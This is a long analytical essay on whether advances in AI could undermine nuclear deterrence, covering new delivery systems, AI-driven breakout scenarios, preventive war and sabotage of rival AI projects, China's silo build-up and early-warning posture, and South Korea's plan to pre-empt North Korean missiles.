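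| Weapon | How it avoids defences | Value in a surprise attack | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered torpedo (Russia's Poseidon) | Crosses the ocean under water | Low, because it would take days | A reactor accident at sea |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile (Russia's Burevestnik) | Flies low, by indirect routes | Low, because it would take many hours | A crash that spreads radioactive material |
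| Gliding warhead (such as Russia's Avangard) | Manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere, below interceptors that work in space | High | Ground radars detect it late |
| Orbital delivery (tested by China) | Can approach from the south instead of over the Arctic | High | It may arrive with little warning |
| Nuclear anti-satellite weapon (under development in Russia) | Destroys or disables satellites | Could help to open an attack | It could also blind warning systems |

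Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin in October 2025 that the Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. That is roughly 930 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner and far too slow to hit American missiles before they left their silos. The torpedo would be slower still. Both weapons could devastate cities, but they suit retaliation much better than a disarming strike, so they could reassure Russia without endangering American missiles. Their reactors, however, carry a risk of accidents. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian test site killed at least five nuclear specialists, and American officials linked it to the Burevestnik.

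A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable hundreds of interceptors at once, along with the satellites of many countries outside the war. The United States is putting new missile-tracking satellites in low orbit, so an attack meant to disable the interceptors could look like an attempt to hide a missile launch. Leaders who had just lost those satellites would think a nuclear strike more likely, and would therefore be much more willing to believe the next warning.

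Gliding warheads and orbital delivery are more troubling than the slow weapons because they could reach command centres quickly. China's tests in July and August 2021 sent a vehicle partway around the world before it glided down. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, where Hays says the closure of radars in Texas and Georgia has left a gap in American radar coverage. China may want these weapons only to ensure it can retaliate, but they would also make it easier to kill American leaders in a surprise attack. Golden Dome's first stage is meant to counter this danger, among others.

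## Could a state far ahead in AI outrun the other side's countermeasures?

Decoys, tunnels and extra missiles protect an arsenal only if a state can build them before its rival learns how to defeat them. If AI could do most weapons design, a state with much better AI might field new sensors, interceptors and missiles faster than its rival could respond. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, set out a detailed version of this argument in 2026 and a shorter one in the AI Frontiers article.

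### A breakout in two to five years

Pimpale imagines a time between 2032 and 2038 when either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. The leader's systems can do most programming and routine office work around the clock, but they are not necessarily superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all mental work. He estimates that the leader could disarm its rival two to five years after gaining a large enough lead. Russia, which has no significant AI industry, appears mainly as a possible victim.

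The leading state would have to prevent or delay a launch on warning, find almost all the submarines and mobile launchers, and shoot down whatever survived. Pimpale thinks delaying the launch depends least on AI. Missiles fired on a low path from submarines near the coast could reach inland silos in about ten minutes, while the target's leaders would probably need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

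Most other targets are at known bases in peacetime, so he considers a surprise attack the easiest kind. Missile defence would then have to stop perhaps a few dozen missiles instead of a whole arsenal. He thinks this makes the plan workable, because an attacker would probably miss something.

But building a large missile defence would warn the rival. An attacker might disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, in breach of the Outer Space Treaty, but Pimpale accepts that it could hardly hide a vast fleet of interceptors. He expects the defence to take three to five years to build. In that time, a worried rival could send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons, which would make them harder to hit than in peacetime. The leader could also build the defence openly and hope that the rival gave in without a war, but the rival would then have even longer to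 respond.

### Would weapons become ten times cheaper?

The AI Frontiers article relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. The article then supposes that AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while a rival without the same AI still pays $1 million for each missile. Defence would then cost a tenth as much as attack. But this example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, while the article forecasts only a tenfold fall. That would bring an interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as a missile, so the defender would have to spend as much as the attacker even if every interceptor hit its target.

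A tenfold fall in costs already looks optimistic. The article examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administrative work such as finance, contracts and legal advice took another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all this work free of charge, 31 to 51 percent of the costs would remain, so spending would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove roughly 70 to 80 percent of the cost of making and launching the rockets.

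Some of that is also office work, according to the article, and many parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering behind them. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. This is a good reason to expect large savings on specialised parts, but a much weaker reason to expect them on fuel or concrete.

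Pimpale's own figures for ground-based interceptors show the difficulty. He expects the price of an American interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million. But its silo costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. The combined price would therefore fall from about $91 million to about $24 million, less than a fourfold drop. Putting several interceptors together, as he suggests, would save more.

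Pimpale also proposes putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion, half of it for launches. That is $200,000 each, roughly a hundredth of what the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome implies. Even a fleet that size might be too small. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes about 10,000 interceptors, because most are out of range at any moment. The fleet could therefore stop ten missiles fired in quick succession from one place, but a single Russian missile submarine carries 16. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower figure, 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile, but says that a modern missile with a faster boost would require many times more.

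### Fast software and slow factories

Pimpale's forecast of AI progress already looks too slow. He wrote that AI systems in 2026 could handle tasks that take a person about an hour, and he expected them to handle tasks that take several days in the early 2030s. By late 2026, they were finishing many software jobs that take a person a day. The software his scenario needs could therefore arrive well before 2032.

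The hardware may take much longer. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part used to take. For a weapons programme,

total time = building and testing time + (design time ÷ speed-up)

Suppose that a programme would take ten years without AI:

| Share of the time spent on design and software | Total time if AI does that work ten times faster | Total time if AI does it instantly |
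|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |

If building and testing take half the time, even an AI that designed the system instantly would only halve the wait. Pimpale's interceptors would weigh about a tonne each, so putting 100,000 of them in orbit with rockets that could lift 100 tonnes would take 1,000 launches, or about five a week for four years. Better robots, which the AI Frontiers forecast does not rely on, could speed up the factories, but somebody would still have to test the finished system against realistic targets.

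### Cheap countermeasures and an attack nobody can rehearse

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, answered arguments like Pimpale's in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They argued that AI cannot change how sound travels through seawater or make a warhead reach a deeply buried bunker. A weaker state also has many cheap ways to protect itself. It can hang nets over roads, drive its launchers faster or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. It can also add disturbances to its missile tests to mislead any missile defence software that a rival trains on observations of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who also thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

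An attacker could test its satellites and interceptors separately, but it could never rehearse a simultaneous attack on every real submarine, silo and launcher. Suppose the plan has five parts, and tests suggest that each has a 95 percent chance of working. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five work is only about 77 percent, and the tests might have missed problems that appear only in a real war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that said it had found all of China's nuclear weapons, and whether he would stake the country on it. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons.

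Pimpale replies that the leading state could find ways around new countermeasures faster than its rival could invent them. That is plausible for jamming or cyberattack, where both sides mostly write software. It is less convincing for nets and tunnels, which are physical defenses that better software may not overcome.

For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether one state can turn AI into a military advantage faster than another can adapt. If it can, there will be a period when the other state is vulnerable:

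length of the period = time until the rival notices + time it needs to respond − time the leader needs to build

Here are three cases with assumed times, all counted from the start of the leader's project:

| The leader's project | Time to build | The rival notices after | The rival's response | Period of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | 4 years | 1 year | More warheads on existing missiles, in 2 years | None |
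| Missile defence | 4 years | 1 year | New submarines, in 6 years | 3 years |
| Better search software for existing satellites | 6 months | 2 years | Decoys and tunnels, in 1 year | 2½ years |

Rivals can see a huge missile defence being built, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice when the United States starts using better software to analyse intelligence it already collects. This is the most worrying part of the breakout argument, because such a change needs no new factories. But software alone would not stop the missiles that survived an attack, and an army or navy would still need time to test it and learn to trust it.

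The countermeasures carry their own risks. For instance, launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence would probably survive, but they do not expect the resulting arms race to be safe.

### Time helps only a state that can use it

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle view, arguing that nuclear weapons will still give a state time, but that only a state with its own advanced AI will be able to use it. In the paper's hypothetical, the United States acquires modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before Soviet forces became safer, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to strike before the United States did. In reality, missiles improved slowly enough for both sides to adapt.

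The essay therefore predicts that American AI will affect countries differently. China could probably keep its deterrent, because its own AI industry could help it find new ways to protect its weapons. Russia has many more warheads but very little AI, so the essay predicts that its economy and armed forces will become obsolete until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure. The leading state might not need to attack. It could build overwhelming conventional forces, secretly damage a rival's industry and demand one concession at a time, though it could never be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear response.

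The forecast for Russia is doubtful. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but can still do little to coerce it on the issues it cares about most. Russia could become much poorer and still keep enough working missiles to destroy American cities.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether deterrence survives matters more than who wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If deterrence survives, the winner could not conquer the loser, but it could still win conventional wars over places for which the loser would not risk nuclear war, such as the South China Sea.

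Goldstein and Salib expect that if AGI threatens deterrence, there will be danger whichever state is ahead, because frightened states would take desperate measures. One might build a system that fired its missiles unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. Another might threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI would make arsenals that vulnerable. Nuclear weapons use fairly old technology and are not connected to networks, so hackers could not reach them directly but might reach the systems that send launch orders.

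The main disagreements are about how quickly a weaker state can respond and how much retaliation an attacker could prevent:

| | Pimpale | Winter-Levy and Lalwani | *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mainly protects arsenals today? | The high cost of attacking them | Physical limits and the need for near-perfect success | Rivals have had time to adapt |
| Can a state with weaker AI keep up? | For a while, but the leader adapts faster | Probably, because many countermeasures are cheap | Not for long, if it has no AI industry |
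| What if some weapons survive? | Missile defence could stop a few dozen missiles | Even one submarine could deny the attacker victory | Missile defence might stop the rest, but would take years to build |

Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case when the leading state needs a huge missile defence, because its rivals would see it being built. Their case is weaker when the rival is a state such as China, which usually has few submarines at sea and might not notice an improvement in American search software. None of these analysts can say how large a lead in AI a state would need to outrun countermeasures.

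### Acting before it is too late

A state that expects to become weaker may want to attack while it still can, which is called preventive war. It fears what its rival will be able to do in five or ten years, whereas Schelling's householder fears that he is about to be shot.

Promises may not remove that fear. Pimpale draws on a 1995 article in which Fearon argued that states may go to war because they cannot bind themselves to an agreement. The state leading in AI might sincerely promise not to exploit its position, but once it could disarm its rival, the rival could not enforce that promise.

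*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two precedents for such thinking: the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack.

Suppose that the leaders of a state that is falling behind see a 40 percent chance that their rival will soon be able to disarm them, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use this power to dominate them. If domination would cost them 100, their expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. A cyberattack on the rival's AI would halve the danger and cost 5 in retaliation. A missile attack on its data centres would end the danger, but would carry a 30 percent chance of a nuclear war that also costs 100, so its expected cost is 30:

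| Chance that the rival will be able to disarm them | Net gain from a cyberattack | Net gain from a missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | −10 |
| 80% | 15 | 10 |

As the leaders' fear grows, a missile attack starts to look better than doing nothing, though a cyberattack still looks best. But if reassurance convinced them that there was only a 10 percent chance that the rival would try to dominate them, neither attack would be worthwhile, even in the second row. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that American promises of restraint could be valuable if rivals are uncertain about what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. It would be much harder to reassure rivals who are already convinced that the United States would try to dominate them.

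*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence makes war more likely. The usual reason for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and a rival that believes this has a motive to attack before the race ends.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that most governments would go that far, because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so she argues that faster development could make the world more stable. Faster development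 might shorten that period, but it would also leave a frightened rival less time to look for a peaceful solution.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the temptation to act early into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from trying. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

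The attacks could escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, with insiders or hackers corrupting an AI's training so that it performed poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations might follow and, as a last resort, missile attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could prevent all this. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it.

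Hidden sabotage is plausible, partly because engineers often struggle to explain why a training run went wrong. Pimpale describes a 2024 case in which an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently disrupted his colleagues' AI training for months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points to Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

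An open attack is less plausible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Pimpale adds that many American data centres are near Washington, so missiles aimed at them could look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders. An attack might also come too late, since a state could keep using AI that it had already trained.

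Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims, each of which assumes that the ones above it are true. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) China is the state that fears falling behind:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear deterrence might survive |
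| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China might fear escalation |
| The United States backs down | 60% | It might think China is bluffing |

Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims are true. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That would not necessarily mean war, since the attacks could be entirely digital, but it is a serious risk to take for a 25 percent chance of success.

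The risk could grow as computer security improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack. In the example above, leaders who saw an 80 percent danger preferred a cyberattack. If better security made cyberattacks ineffective, their best remaining option would be a missile attack, the most dangerous way to stop a rival's project.

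## Are China and North Korea building up because they fear a disarming strike?

China and North Korea each have an arsenal small enough that a stronger enemy might consider destroying it, and each is enlarging it. If fear of a disarming strike is the reason, their leaders should have feared one before the build-up began, and they should be building weapons that would survive it. This is largely true of North Korea but only partly true of China. AI explains little of what China has built so far, although it may affect what China does next.

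### Chinese fears about American AI

In November 2026 the New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The main worry, according to Stanciuc's *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026), is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. According to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), an Arabic account of the review, Brown also warned that the United States might become able to strike as soon as it saw the missiles move. Moving launchers out of their garrisons in a crisis, which is meant to protect them, would then expose them to attack.

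In the most quoted sentence, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States "could compress the decision-making process" from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. They were writing about American decisions, though Al Bayan takes them to mean that leaders in a nuclear crisis would have only 90 seconds to decide. AI would not make American missiles fly faster, so Chinese leaders would have as long as before to respond to a launch.

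Faster American decisions could still endanger mobile launchers. Suppose a satellite spots one, commanders take 15 minutes to decide to fire, and the missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 30 kilometres away by then. If the decision took 90 seconds, the launcher could get only 21 kilometres away, and the area to search would be about half as large. But a president planning a first strike would make the main decision beforehand, so AI would mostly speed up retargeting weapons against launchers that had moved.

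The studies are good evidence that Chinese military researchers worry about American AI, but much weaker evidence about why Xi Jinping, China's leader, ordered more missiles. Researchers can exaggerate a threat to win funding, or repeat American predictions about what AI will do. Published opinion has also been a poor guide to Chinese nuclear policy before. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, notes that shortly before foreign analysts discovered China's new silo fields, senior Chinese experts were arguing that their deterrent was still largely credible and needed only modest improvements.

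### What has China built?

The Nuclear Notebook by Kristensen and colleagues shows how much has changed:

| | Before the expansion | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | low 200s (Pentagon estimate, 2020) | about 620 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 18 | 368 once construction is finished |
| Launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile | 18 in 2018 | about 300 |
| Range of submarine missiles | 7,200 km | about 10,000 km on refitted boats |
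| Bombers with a nuclear role | none until about 2018 | about 20 |

Most of the new silos are in three desert fields in northern China, where construction began in March 2020. The Yumen field has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90. The silos are about three kilometres apart and too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach. China is also adding 30 silos for an older liquid-fuelled missile in the mountains further south and east.

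Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments knows how many of the desert silos are in use. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide or shelter repairs.

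China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to hit the American bases on Guam. Most DF-26s probably have conventional roles, but if the United States attacked the conventional ones, it could destroy nuclear ones by mistake. China might also frighten the United States by preparing to fire a conventional DF-26, because it could be mistaken for a nuclear one.

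At sea, China is fitting its six missile submarines with the longer-range JL-3 missile. It could reach the north-western United States from the Bohai Sea in the north, but none of the lower 48 states from the South China Sea. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired what was probably the older JL-2 more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the test highlighted continuing uncertainty about China's motives. The Pentagon thinks China had already replaced the JL-2 on its submarines, so the test may have been more a political signal than a step towards a new capability.

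China still keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. The Washington Times (2026) describes a study by a military think tank that found China's mountain storage sites vulnerable to American strikes or disruption. A government that expected a surprise attack would have a strong reason to spread its warheads among its missile units. Chinese leaders seem to worry more about losing control of the warheads, and Xi's dismissal of senior missile officers for corruption has probably made him less willing to hand them over to those units. But China is digging tunnels that could store warheads at two of its silo fields, so it may start keeping more of them near its missiles.

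### Would the new missiles survive?

The CSIS article on attacks against strategic forces uses a version of Wu's model to estimate how much of China's force would survive an American nuclear strike. It finds that China should not expect any of its current silos to survive. Even if China loaded all its new silos by 2035, only two or three of their missiles would be left. If China had already dispersed its mobile launchers, up to 22 might survive a strike in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Thirty warheads could devastate American cities, but supporters of a stronger American missile defence hope to stop that many.

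The silos look more useful if one counts the warheads needed to destroy them. Firing two warheads at each of 368 silos would take 736. CSIS assumes that the United States would hold back half of its roughly 1,770 deployed warheads to deter Russia. After the attack on the silos, it would have about 150 left for China's mobile launchers, submarines, bomber bases and command posts. The silos would therefore help other Chinese weapons survive even if every silo were destroyed. They would also let China fire more warheads at the United States if it launched before the attack arrived.

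### The "early warning counterstrike"

The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese military writers call an "early warning counterstrike". China has built large radars and had probably launched five early-warning satellites by early 2025. It also practises firing quickly. In an exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Crews would normally have tried to get away, but the commander ordered them to launch from where they were.

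Kristensen and colleagues caution that the battalion may have had conventional missiles, and that China may want to be able to launch quickly in a crisis without planning to do so on warning alone. If the warning was correct, launching on it would be compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. While most warheads remain in storage, half an hour's warning would be too short to fit them to missiles. China could therefore launch on warning on a large scale only after a crisis had led it to bring out the warheads, when its leaders would also be most likely to believe a false alarm.

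China has built infrared satellites and radar, the two kinds of sensor that the United States uses to check a warning. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, doubt that China requires both to confirm an attack separately before launching a counterstrike. Chinese researchers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and proposed combining several radar scans to filter them out. But Richter and Tom found few proposals for political safeguards that might slow a response. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, a Chinese military university praised a missile-force research official for removing security measures that slowed command.

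Some Chinese researchers hope AI can make warnings more reliable without making them slower. Their software would combine measurements from many sensors into one assessment. The software could correct for noise in any single sensor and keep the system working if one failed. But like the system the Pentagon is planning, it could also hide disagreement between sensors that would reveal a false alarm.

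Richter and Tom admit that nobody can be very confident about such a secret system, and China may have safeguards that its researchers do not discuss in public. Some Chinese experts understand the danger. One argued against automated retaliation in the military's newspaper in 2021, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. According to Al Bayan, a 2026 study from two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false data in a crisis and lead commanders into disastrous decisions.

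### Vulnerable, ambitious or both?

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, 2023) attributes China's nuclear expansion mainly to fear. "Entangled" means that the nuclear and conventional rivalries intensify each other. The researchers studied Chinese-language sources and found that strategists increasingly saw American conventional weapons and other non-nuclear technology as a threat to China's nuclear forces. The strategists also feared that the United States might use a few low-yield nuclear weapons in a regional war, partly because the regional conventional balance had shifted. The researchers found only limited evidence that China was giving up its old strategy of surviving an attack and retaliating.

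Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks politics matters more. He points out that China did not expand its arsenal much after Ronald Reagan announced a huge missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. American weapons then improved gradually and fairly openly, while China's build-up was sudden. When foreign researchers found the silos, Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills. Zhao argues that if American weapons were the main reason, China could have said so and put pressure on the United States.

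Zhao argues that Xi expected relations with the United States to get worse and came to see the country as a threat to the survival of Communist rule. In Zhao's account, Xi believes a larger arsenal will make Americans accept China's political system and treat China as an equal. There is good evidence that Xi took an early interest in the arsenal. The Japan Times (2024) reports that in December 2012, 19 days after taking power, he told his missile commanders that their force was a "pillar of our status as a great power" and that they should prepare for "military intervention by a powerful enemy".

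Many American officials think China wants more than a secure ability to retaliate. Some have said it is trying to "match, or in some areas surpass" the United States, and a 2022 Pentagon review warned that China could use its new weapons to coerce its neighbours. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis 2025) accepts that China's forces looked purely defensive for several decades, but says that developments since the late 2010s, including missiles with several warheads each, have caused alarm.

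The build-up's sudden start supports Zhao, because no single American weapon that could explain its scale appeared just before it. But a threat can grow gradually until a government decides that its old force is no longer enough. By the late 2010s, American submarine warheads had become accurate enough to destroy nearly all of China's few silos. In 2019 the United States also left a treaty that had banned it from deploying the kind of land-based missiles it might put near China. China began building the silo fields the next year, although it must have planned them earlier.

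The choice of silos is weaker evidence for Zhao's view than it first appears. He argues that China could have overcome missile defences more cheaply with decoys or manoeuvring warheads, as Russia has tried to do. That is a good argument against missile defence being China's main motive. But Zhao accepts that large numbers of silos may help prevent a disarming strike, and silos could be quicker to build than a fleet of quiet submarines.

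The size of China's force fits fear of a disarming strike better than it fits a drive for parity. If one missile in 20 survived an American strike, China would have had about two left of the 45 that could reach American cities in 2016. With 600 missiles, it would have 30 left. The Pentagon once projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, though its recent reports have dropped that projection. Even 1,500 would be less than half the present American stockpile. China said in a November 2025 policy paper that it kept its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" (described in Liang 2026). It has never said what that level is. If the minimum depends on how many weapons would survive an American attack, it rises whenever American forces improve.

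Low-yield weapons are the best evidence for the American view. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons for the DF-26 and for a missile carried by its bombers. Small warheads do not help an arsenal survive, but they could make it easier to threaten or fight a limited nuclear war. China may want them as a response to American low-yield weapons, which worry the strategists Hiim and colleagues studied, but they would give China these options whatever its reasons.

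The most likely explanation for China's buildup is that Xi wanted a larger force for political reasons, and that real weaknesses in the old force made the expansion easier to justify and shaped what the military bought. Even Zhao finds both insecurity and ambition in Xi's thinking. If Xi mainly fears American hostility, promises to limit particular weapons may do little to reassure him.

### How much of China's build-up is due to AI?

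AI explains very little of China's build-up so far. Xi gave his instructions for it in 2012, and the silo fields were under construction more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* says American missile defence alarms Chinese experts most, although it also mentions American efforts to watch mobile missiles from space. China's warhead production slowed in 2024 while AI was improving quickly. The slowdown may have had technical causes, but it doesn't support the idea that AI was speeding up the build-up.

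AI may affect China's future decisions more than its past ones. If China's leaders lose faith in their mobile launchers, they could fill the remaining silos, keep warheads on missiles in peacetime or rely more on early warning. All three would be easier now that China has built the silos and satellites, whatever its reasons for building them.

The American reaction to China's build-up gives China further grounds for fear. Perry World House says American concern about it was one of the main obstacles to extending New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has said the United States will focus on "limited options" to manage nuclear escalation in a conventional war. This focus is meant to strengthen deterrence, but Chinese strategists already feared limited nuclear attacks.

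### South Korea's plan to disarm the North

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it plans to use conventional ones to destroy North Korea's. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021) describes a three-part strategy. The first part, called Kill Chain, would detect North Korean missiles that were about to launch and destroy them on the ground. Missile defences would try to stop the rest. The third part, which South Korea announced after the North's fifth nuclear test in September 2016, is retaliation against the North's leaders and military headquarters. Bowers and Hiim see the strategy partly as insurance in case the United States abandons South Korea.

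AI could help find mobile missile launchers. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes secret American research on using AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. South Korea has bought surveillance drones and planned its own radar satellites, which would give AI more data to analyse.

South Korea's plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch originally allowed 30 minutes between detecting launch preparations and destroying the launcher. By 2018 an American general thought the North could launch in about 12 minutes. In that time, a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cover only 180 kilometres, even if AI identified the target and leaders approved the strike instantly. A ballistic missile could travel 500 kilometres in about six minutes, leaving about six minutes for everything else. To be reasonably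 sure of striking in time, South Korea would have to attack before it was certain that the North would fire.

A South Korean disarming strike would also have to hit many targets. South Korean lawmakers have suggested that the North has as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. Estimates of its warheads ranged from 30 to 100 when Bowers and Hiim were writing, but South Korea could not tell which missiles carried them, so it would probably have to attack them all. According to a South Korean news report, the country wanted enough missiles to destroy 70 percent of the North's long-range artillery and missiles within 24 hours. If it destroyed 70 percent of 200 launchers in that time, 60 would be left.

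Bowers and Hiim calculate that South Korea's F-15K fighters could fire 86 long-range cruise missiles in a first attack, assuming that 43 of the 59 aircraft were ready and each carried two. Those aircraft would also have to help protect Seoul from North Korean artillery. South Korea is therefore far from able to disarm the North by itself. But North Korean leaders still have to consider what the South could do together with the United States, and what both countries might be able to do in ten years.

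### North Korea's response

North Korea has made its missiles harder to destroy. By 2020 it had shown that it could fire several at once from mobile launchers, on different paths to confuse missile defences. Many of the new missiles have short ranges, so Bowers and Hiim think these tests strongly suggest that North Korea is trying to defeat the South's strategy. It has also spread out its launch sites. In 2021 it fired missiles from a train, and in 2022 it said it had launched one from beneath a reservoir.

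Solid fuel makes the missiles even harder to destroy before launch. Crews often have to fill a liquid-fuelled missile shortly before firing it, which takes time and requires tanker trucks that a satellite might notice. A solid-fuelled missile is stored with its fuel inside, so crews can skip this step. North Korea used solid fuel in many of its newer short-range missiles and first tested a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile in April 2023.

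In September 2022 North Korea also adopted a law that calls for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack, even a conventional one, on its leaders or nuclear forces is close. This looks like a direct answer to South Korea's threat against the leadership. The law gives South Korea and the United States a reason to fear that killing Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, would not prevent a launch, though it leaves unclear whether officers could actually fire without his order.

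Fear of a disarming strike explains the design of North Korea's forces better than it explains why the country has nuclear weapons. Its nuclear programme began decades before South Korea announced Kill Chain in 2012. Short-range nuclear missiles could also help it threaten the South or fight a war, and mobility and solid fuel would be useful to an aggressor too. But the North has good reason to fear such a strike, since its enemies have openly planned for one.

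### Each side prepares to act first

South Korea's planned spending on the strategy rose from about $7 billion for 2016–20 to nearly $28 billion for 2020–24. Most of that increase came under President Moon Jae-in, who was trying to negotiate with the North and had given the strategy a less threatening name. South Korea also considered building nuclear-powered submarines that could wait outside the North's ports and follow its missile submarines. The North wants missile submarines partly to protect its weapons from attack.

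The United States has tried to reassure South Korea that it does not need nuclear weapons of its own. In April 2023 the two governments agreed to consult more closely on nuclear planning, and in July an American missile submarine visited South Korea for the first time in more than 40 years. In October 2024 South Korea set up a strategic command to bring together its missiles, stealth fighters and other advanced conventional weapons. These steps may make South Korea less likely to build its own bomb, but North Korea can also see them as preparations for an attack. According to Perry World House, North Korea shows no interest in slowing its work on nuclear-capable missiles and other delivery systems.

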